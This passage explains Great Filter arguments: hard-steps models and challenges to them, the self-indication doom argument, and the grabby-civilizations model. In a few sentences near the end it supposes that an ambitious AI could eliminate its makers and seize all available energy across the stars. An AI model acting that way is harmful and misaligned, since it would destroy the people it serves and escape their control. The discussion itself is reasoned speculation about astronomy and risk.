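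Hanson uses the same spacing to argue that developing big brains was probably not a hard step. Brains grew fairly steadily within the last half billion years, which is short compared with the expected gap of 1.5 billion. If he is right, most of the difficulty would come before intelligent toolmakers appear, which is where the inevitability claim begins. Toolmakers would then be rare because complex life is rare, rather than because they are later destroyed.

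Mills, Macalady and colleagues challenged Carter's model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They argue that a step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out and leaving no trace, or that the first lineage to succeed may have occupied the niche and kept others from following. They also argue that the timing of our appearance could reflect conditions on Earth rather than luck. Animals like us need plenty of oxygen, which took billions of years to accumulate in Earth's air, so we may have appeared about as soon as conditions allowed.

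If Mills and colleagues are right, the late arrival of humans no longer suggests that intelligence is improbable. Other planets with similar histories might produce it on a similar schedule, and the silence would again need an explanation, possibly something that happens to species after they reach our stage. But Mills and colleagues offer alternatives to hard steps and have not shown that the steps are easy. Life may also begin so rarely that the sky would be silent even if the later steps were easy.

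Another argument against rarity starts from the fact that we exist. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, applied the self-indication assumption, which holds that we should favor possible worlds in proportion to how many observers like us they contain. For example, there could be two versions of a galaxy with a million suitable planets. In the first, only one planet produces a species that gets as far as humans have, and that species spreads. In the second, all million planets produce such a species, but only one spreads. The second version contains a million times as many species in our position, so the assumption multiplies its odds relative to the first by a million. Hanson reported the result in *Very Bad News* and wrote that, given a great filter, "self-indication implies doom".

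The assumption is controversial because it treats a theory as more probable just for containing more observers. Followed strictly, it would let cosmologists favor a larger universe without any astronomical observations. Even if the assumption is sound, the doom it predicts has to be invisible from a distance. That rules out an AI that goes on to use the stars, but allows an AI that dies with its makers, a war, or a permanent ban on leaving home.

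### Too fast to see coming

Visible machines could be common without anyone like us having seen them, if they travel nearly as fast as light. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that we can only be asking about them on a planet that no expanding civilization has reached. Machines that fast would arrive soon after the first sign of them. From 100,000 light-years away, machines traveling at 99.9% of light speed would give about 100 years' warning. At half the speed of light, the warning would be 100,000 years, and astronomers would be much more likely to live at a time when they could see the machines approaching.

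Others in the discussion replied that this doesn't explain why we appeared so late. Many stars in the galaxy are billions of years older than the Sun. If civilizations were common and spread this fast, the first ones would have taken nearly all the planets long ago, and most species that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier than we do.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) build on both points in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They consider humans early because small stars can shine for trillions of years and hard steps are more likely to succeed on planets that last longer. Most intelligent life should therefore arise far in the future, unless something prevents it. They propose that the obstacle is "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and stop new civilizations from arising there. A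 species like ours therefore has to appear before they fill the universe.

Each of the model's three parameters comes from an observation. The number of hard steps in Earth's history determines how steeply the rate of new grabby civilizations rises with time. The date of humanity's appearance suggests how common they are, and the fact that we see none suggests that they expand at a large fraction of light speed. By these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, although they are so far apart that our galaxy may never have contained one. If they develop from quiet civilizations, we should expect at least one other quiet civilization in our galaxy's history only if the chance of a quiet civilization becoming grabby is below about 1 in 10,000.

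That figure counts against the view that many toolmakers in the galaxy have fallen to ambitious AI. An AI that sought all the energy it could get would turn a quiet civilization into a grabby one, and this could have happened in only a tiny fraction of cases. However, the model applies whether a grabby civilization is run by an AI that eliminated its makers or by the makers themselves, with machines that obey them. The expanding edge might look the same to an astronomer in either case.

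Ivliev adds that if expansion is quiet, not seeing an edge is weaker evidence that none is approaching. Hanson and his co-authors also allow for subtler changes, in which case the expansion could be slower and astronomers might find faint arcs in the sky. Otherwise they expect humanity's descendants to meet a grabby civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.
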